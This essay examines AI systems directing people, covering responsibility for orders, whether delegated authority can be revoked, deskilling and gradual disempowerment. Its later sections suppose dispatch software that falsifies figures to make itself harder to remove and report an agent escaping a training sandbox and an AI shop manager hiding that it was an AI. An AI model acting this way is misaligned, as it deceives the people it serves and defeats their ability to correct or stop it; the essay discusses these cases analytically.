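Parents who learn that a machine sent their daughter into the battle that killed her may want to know whom to blame. The law can name a person further up the chain of command, as Sparrow and Henschke expect it to, but the parents may want more than a name. Sparrow said in the podcast that computers will not be "wracked by regret", stand trial for war crimes or explain to a grieving relative why a son has come home in a body bag.

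A commander can do all three if she knows enough to explain honestly. "I trusted the program" may be true, but it explains little. *Algorithmic Authority and Moral Responsibility* (Karpova, 2025) describes how AI's growing part in decisions about healthcare, law, finance and national security is straining traditional ideas of responsibility. The objection is strongest if nobody has agreed in advance to answer for what the software does. If someone has agreed, and has the power to limit or stop the software, the objection sets a condition on machine direction but does not rule it out.

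### The same order from an officer and from a machine

Sparrow and Henschke conclude that the ethics of command by machines does not look very different from the ethics of command in general. Suppose two soldiers, Marsh and Reed, each receive an order to hold a bridge for twenty minutes while forty wounded people escape. Both obey, the wounded get away, and both soldiers die. Marsh's order came from his captain, who thought about it for a minute and picked him because he was the nearest person with the right weapon. Reed's came from software that had the same information and picked him for the same reason.

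The two orders are equally good by Raz's test. If both men consented to serve under whatever commanded them, consent doesn't distinguish the orders either. Neither man had time to appeal, so the republican has the same objection to both orders. And since each order saved forty people, neither implies that a soldier's life counts for little.

Afterwards, Marsh's parents can ask the captain why she chose their son, and she can tell them what she weighed. The brigade commander who authorised the software can explain to Reed's parents why she trusted it and show them its log, but she cannot tell them who decided the escape was worth their son's life, because no person made that decision.

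If the captain had read Reed's order and agreed to it before the software sent it, his parents would have much the same answer as Marsh's, even though a machine composed the order. If she had sent Marsh without a thought, because his name was at the top of a list, his parents would have much the same complaint as Reed's. These cases suggest that the parents can reasonably want a person to have considered their son's life before risking it. Human command does not guarantee this, so Sparrow and Henschke are right that it can have the same fault. But a captain who fails to consider the life has neglected her duty, and her superiors can hold her to that duty, whereas software that issues orders unreviewed leaves out this consideration by design.

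That is a real loss, but other things may matter more. Most soldiers would probably choose an unconsidered order with a 10% chance of death over a considered one with a 20% chance.

### When machine direction saves lives

Sparrow and Henschke think the case for minotaur teams is "remarkably strong" in war. Quicker and better identification of targets should reduce deaths from friendly fire and give the enemy fewer chances to shoot. Commanders also have a duty not to expose their troops to unnecessary risk. Finally, a side with a just cause has strong moral reasons to fight as effectively as it can, though this last argument does not apply to an army fighting an unjust war.

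The argument is strongest when the people who take the orders are also the people whose lives the orders save. Suppose 40 of 1,000 soldiers would die in a campaign under human direction and 25 under software. If the risk falls evenly, each soldier's chance of dying drops from 4% to 2.5%. The army can then justify the arrangement to each soldier as being in his own interest, which also partly answers the Kantian objection.

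The same number of deaths can be distributed very differently. If the software always sent the same 100 soldiers ahead, 10 of them might die, along with 15 of the other 900. The total would still be 25, but the risk for those 100 would have risen from 4% to 10%. The army could no longer tell them that machine direction was good for them. It would have to argue that they owed the sacrifice to the rest, and explain why soldiers should not take turns going first.

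Saving lives also justifies less machine authority than it first seems to. If software finds a safer route and an officer has ten minutes to consider it, she can issue the order herself and lose nothing. A machine's instruction needs to bind people directly only where waiting for a person to review and issue it would lead to deaths, as in a mid-air conflict, or where letting people judge when to overrule it would lose more lives than it saved. Sparrow himself doubts that a mission as broad as "Win this war" is the right level of decision to hand to AI.

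Sparrow and Henschke think that anyone reaching an overall verdict would have to resolve a conflict between Kantian intuitions and consequentialist ones, which judge an arrangement by its results. The conflict is sharpest when machine direction saves many lives by exposing a few people to risks that nobody could justify to them. It is much milder when everyone the software directs is safer and a person has agreed to answer for it.

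### Ordering and killing

Sparrow and Henschke write that if it is wrong to let machines tell people what to do, it is difficult to see how letting machines kill people could be permissible. Killing someone is normally far worse than giving them an order. Anyone who objects to machine orders may therefore have to accept that autonomous weapons are more troubling than many military ethicists and policymakers acknowledge.

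Taken literally, the first half of the claim covers traffic lights, so it must be limited to serious orders, such as those that send people into danger. Whether the second half follows depends on why machine orders are wrong. If they are wrong because a machine can't respect persons, or because its power over them expresses contempt, the comparison holds, because a machine that kills an enemy soldier shows him no more respect than one that directs a friendly soldier.

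If machine orders are wrong because a machine lacks the standing to make demands, the comparison with autonomous weapons fails. Giving someone an order involves claiming a right to be obeyed, and attacking them does not. A guard dog may be allowed to bite an intruder without having any authority to give its handler orders. Someone who agrees with Darwall could therefore accept an autonomous weapon that attacks enemy radars and still hold that no machine has authority over the crew that launches it.

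Armies also owe their own members things they do not owe the enemy. A soldier obeys his commanders in return for their care, and he may reasonably expect one of them to think about his life before risking it. An enemy soldier has no such agreement with them, although the laws of war protect him in other ways. A ban on machines giving orders to soldiers could rest on the agreement between soldiers and commanders without implying a ban on autonomous weapons, but it would then protect only the army's own soldiers.

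## Whether people could take the authority back

A commander can be responsible for the orders software gives only while she can still stop them. *Revocability* means that people can in practice take back authority they have delegated to a machine. Some machine direction ends by itself, as when a collision-avoidance instruction lapses once the aircraft have passed each other. Dispatch, scheduling and military planning have no natural end, so to take back authority people have to decide to stop using the software and then do the work without it.

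### Three conditions

A delegation is revocable if three conditions hold:

1. The people who delegated the decision have a legal right to withdraw it.
2. Enough people can still do the work themselves.
3. The organisation can bear the cost of withdrawal.

Whether people could take the authority back also depends on how much time they have. A company might be able to replace its scheduling software within a year but not over a weekend.

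Suppose a city lets software dispatch its ambulances under a contract it can cancel with 30 days' notice. Before the change, 20 dispatchers worked at peak times and each handled six calls an hour, enough for the 120 calls that came in. Eight years later, four people work at peak times. They watch the screens and deal with complaints, and only one has ever dispatched an ambulance. Even if all four were fully skilled, they could handle only 24 calls an hour without the software, and 96 callers would be waiting after the first hour.

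The city still has the legal right to take the authority back, but the second condition is no longer met. The city could hire and train new dispatchers, but that might take a year, and it would have to pay for both the dispatchers and the software in the meantime.

The third condition can fail even when a city has plenty of trained dispatchers. Suppose the software positions ambulances so well that 50 now do the work of 60, and the city has sold the other ten. To stop using the software, the city would have to buy ten ambulances and staff them day and night, at perhaps £600,000 a year each, or let patients wait longer. A council that could not afford £6 million a year would probably keep the software, however much it disliked the software's effect on ambulance crews. The supplier can work this out too, so a threat to cancel the contract would no longer put much pressure on it.

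A military staff that had stopped doing its own planning would have the same problem and less time to fix it, because an enemy could attack while the officers were relearning how to plan.

### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained how people lose the ability to take over from machines. Designers may automate a process because they think its operators are unreliable, yet they still expect the operators to step in when the automation fails. Skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a computer may have lost his expertise. Operators also take over only when something has gone wrong, which is when the job requires more skill than usual.

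An operator who has to take over from a computer in an emergency lacks an up-to-date picture of what is happening. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. An emergency leaves no time for this.

Watching the computer is also hard. When little happens on a display, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on it for more than about half an hour. Bainbridge called it "an impossible task" for an operator to check a computer that the company installed because it makes better decisions than he does, since he has no good basis for judging those decisions.

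She also worried about the next generation of operators. Former manual operators monitored the automated plants of her day, which were "riding on their skills", but later operators would never have had those skills. Three of the city's four dispatchers are in the same position as those later operators, with no earlier skills to relearn.

People who take instructions from software keep practising part of the work. The ambulance crews still drive and treat patients every day, but nobody practises deciding which crew goes where. Bainbridge wrote that someone who follows a computer's advice gets "no practice in being 'intelligent'".

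Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or having them practise on simulators. The most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to intervene. A company that automated to save on staff may be reluctant to pay for that training. Bainbridge knew of one plant where the operators switched the process to manual at night unless managers were there to stop them. She took this as a sign of how much skill matters to people, and running the process by hand probably kept those operators in practice.

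### Measuring lost skill in doctors

Medicine provides some of the best recent data on skill loss. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Software can mark suspected growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. Afterwards the software was on some days and off others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI before and after the doctors began using it.

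The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the change and in 22.4% of 648 unaided examinations after it, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). On days when the software was on, the rate was 25.3%, so the doctors did no better with help than they had without it a few months earlier.

The study was observational, and the centres became busier while it was under way. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The centres carried out 1,382 examinations in the second three-month period, up from 795 in the first. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took. They adjusted for patients' age and sex and still found a decline, but in a later reply to critics they described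 the work as hypothesis-generating.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before AI and 27.2% afterwards. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. Once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients, neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before.

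The two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and may have become less watchful, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. If so, people could more easily take authority back from a machine. The Norwegian trial is also closer to what happens when an organisation withdraws a system. But some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 20 examinations in the last phase, and all 13 had learned the procedure before the trial began. Neither study tested Bainbridge's worry about people who never learn to work unaided.

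In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose the term "skill reallocation", because a doctor who relies on software to spot growths may pay more attention to inspecting hidden areas or deciding what to do next. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the software is absent or wrong. They recommend measuring doctors' performance separately with and without AI and scheduling regular practice without it, much as Bainbridge did for plant operators.

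Both studies measured individual doctors who kept their jobs. An organisation can lose a skill much faster by letting the people who have it leave. The city in the example lost most of its ability to dispatch ambulances because it stopped employing dispatchers, and a refresher course for the remaining four would not replace the others.

### Gradual disempowerment

A single city could probably recover by borrowing dispatchers from its neighbours, unless they had all made the same change. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that whole societies could lose the ability to take authority back, even if no AI system tried to seize power. Their argument has six premises:

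1. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need human labour and thought to function.
3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, both sources of influence weaken.
4. These systems already reward some things that harm people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
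5. The systems affect one another, so companies that profit from AI can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion.
6. If all of them drift away from human interests together, people could permanently lose the power to command resources or influence events.

The second premise matters most. A government funded by income tax needs its citizens to work, which gives it a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to do so. Oil states offer a partial test. Several governments that depend on oil revenue give their citizens little say, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. So if a government no longer depends on its people economically, they may lose some of their influence over it, but not all.

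The third premise describes something that has not yet happened on a national scale. According to the paper, labour has received about 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. A long fall in labour's share as AI spread would support the argument. People might not feel poorer at first, because investments or welfare payments could raise their incomes while their influence over the economy shrank.

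Competition gives organisations a reason to keep using machines to direct people even if they dislike the results. Suppose two delivery companies both use software to direct their drivers, and returning to human dispatchers would add 50p to the cost of each parcel. If both went back, they could both raise their prices and keep their customers. Each has the legal right to go back alone, but it would then lose customers to the other.

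Kulveit and colleagues also describe *anticipatory disinvestment*, in which people stop acquiring skills that they expect machines to take over. If students thought software would soon dispatch every ambulance, few would train as dispatchers. The resulting shortage would push cities to adopt the software, perhaps before it was good enough. So the second condition for revocability can fail before anyone delegates anything.

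Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks the argument in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) treats technology as the main cause of social change and leaves too little room for people to resist. All its feedback loops make matters worse, whereas in real societies a growing threat also produces opposition. He compares this to a run on a bank, in which customers' expectations change the outcome. Workers who expected AI to make them powerless might strike or elect a hostile government long before it did.

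This criticism is strongest against the fifth and sixth premises, which take the argument from weaker human influence to permanent loss. But Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that companies that gained from AI would use their money to prevent it. Opposition would therefore have to come early, because a strike by drivers is a serious threat only while a company still needs them. Jedlička's argument suggests that it may come early, because the most serious disruption may come from people's expectation of advanced AI as well as from the AI itself. He does not promise a good outcome, and he faults the gradual scenarios for discounting the possibility of major social conflict.

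### Machines with aims of their own

Gradual disempowerment could happen even if no machine had aims of its own. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and the result of many agents' actions. A different worry is that a capable AI system might develop aims nobody gave it and direct people towards those aims, perhaps deceiving them about its reasons.

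The two dangers can look the same from outside. Suppose the ambulance software advises the city every year to cut its training in manual dispatch. The city may have told it to save money, in which case the software is doing its job while the city gives up its ability to dispatch ambulances without it. The software may have underestimated how often it fails. Or it may be trying to make itself harder to remove. To establish the last explanation, investigators would need evidence that the other two don't explain. For example, the software might oppose the training even when it cost nothing, or give the city false figures only when it had reason to think nobody would check them. A pattern across many unrelated decisions would be much more convincing than one suspicious recommendation.

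Evidence of gradual disempowerment would come from studying organisations and governments rather than software, because the software might be working as its owners intended. A city could count the staff who can still dispatch ambulances without the software, or switch it off for an hour at a quiet time and measure how long callers wait. For a whole country, researchers would have to find out whether companies and governments became less responsive to people as they needed less human labour.

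Evidence of AI agents misbehaving does not necessarily support the second worry. Luna, the AI shop manager, deceptively left out of its job advertisement that it was an AI, but this served the goal its owners had set. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, an isolated environment for running AI systems. The escape shows that an agent can get past limits set by its developers, but not that it had a lasting aim of its own or would use people to pursue it.

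Making AI systems do exactly what their owners want would deal with the second danger but not the first, because the owners would still have competitive reasons to hand over more decisions. The two dangers can also make each other worse. If a city discovered that its dispatch software had aims of its own, it would need to remove the software quickly, but it could not do so if nobody could take over dispatching the ambulances.

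### What the AI companies have said

AI companies are delegating work to their own models. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Leading work ordinarily means deciding how it proceeds, and supervision means that people can still check or stop it. The percentage does not show whether Claude also chose the research questions, or whether any researcher took instructions from it, since Claude could lead a project in which other AI agents did all the work.

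Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions in which people used the company's coding tool between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it.

That division may be shifting in research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment that compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude matched the researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. A researcher who let Claude choose every next step might still set the overall goal, but would get less practice at making those choices, which are a large part of the job.

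Anthropic has the legal right to stop using Claude in its own research, and most of its senior researchers presumably learned to do research without it. The loss of speed would be a bigger obstacle. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. If so, work that took ten months with AI would take less than twenty without it. A company could survive that delay if its rivals accepted it too, but might otherwise fall badly behind. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing the development of the most advanced AI.

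OpenAI has proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The proposal appears in *People must remain in control of the future*, a post published on November 30, 2026, by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Altman and Brockman add that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding.

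OpenAI suggests measuring capability by *perplexity*, a score of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed this a week earlier. A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so a lower score is better. Constantin points out that the post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen if a company exceeded it.

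An agreed limit would address the problem of the two delivery companies, because a company that held back would no longer fall behind rivals that did not. OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and a shared rule could reduce that kind of disadvantage. But without checks or penalties, each company would still have a reason to break the agreement.

A limit on machines' ability would also do little to ensure that people could take back authority they have already delegated. Simple warehouse software can direct thousands of people, and a city can come to depend on a dispatch program that will never come near superintelligence. European financial law deals with dependence more directly. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and many other financial firms to have exit strategies for outside computing services that support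 their critical functions. A bank must be able to move such a service to another supplier or bring it in-house. But it can meet that requirement by replacing one program with another, even if none of its staff could do the work themselves.
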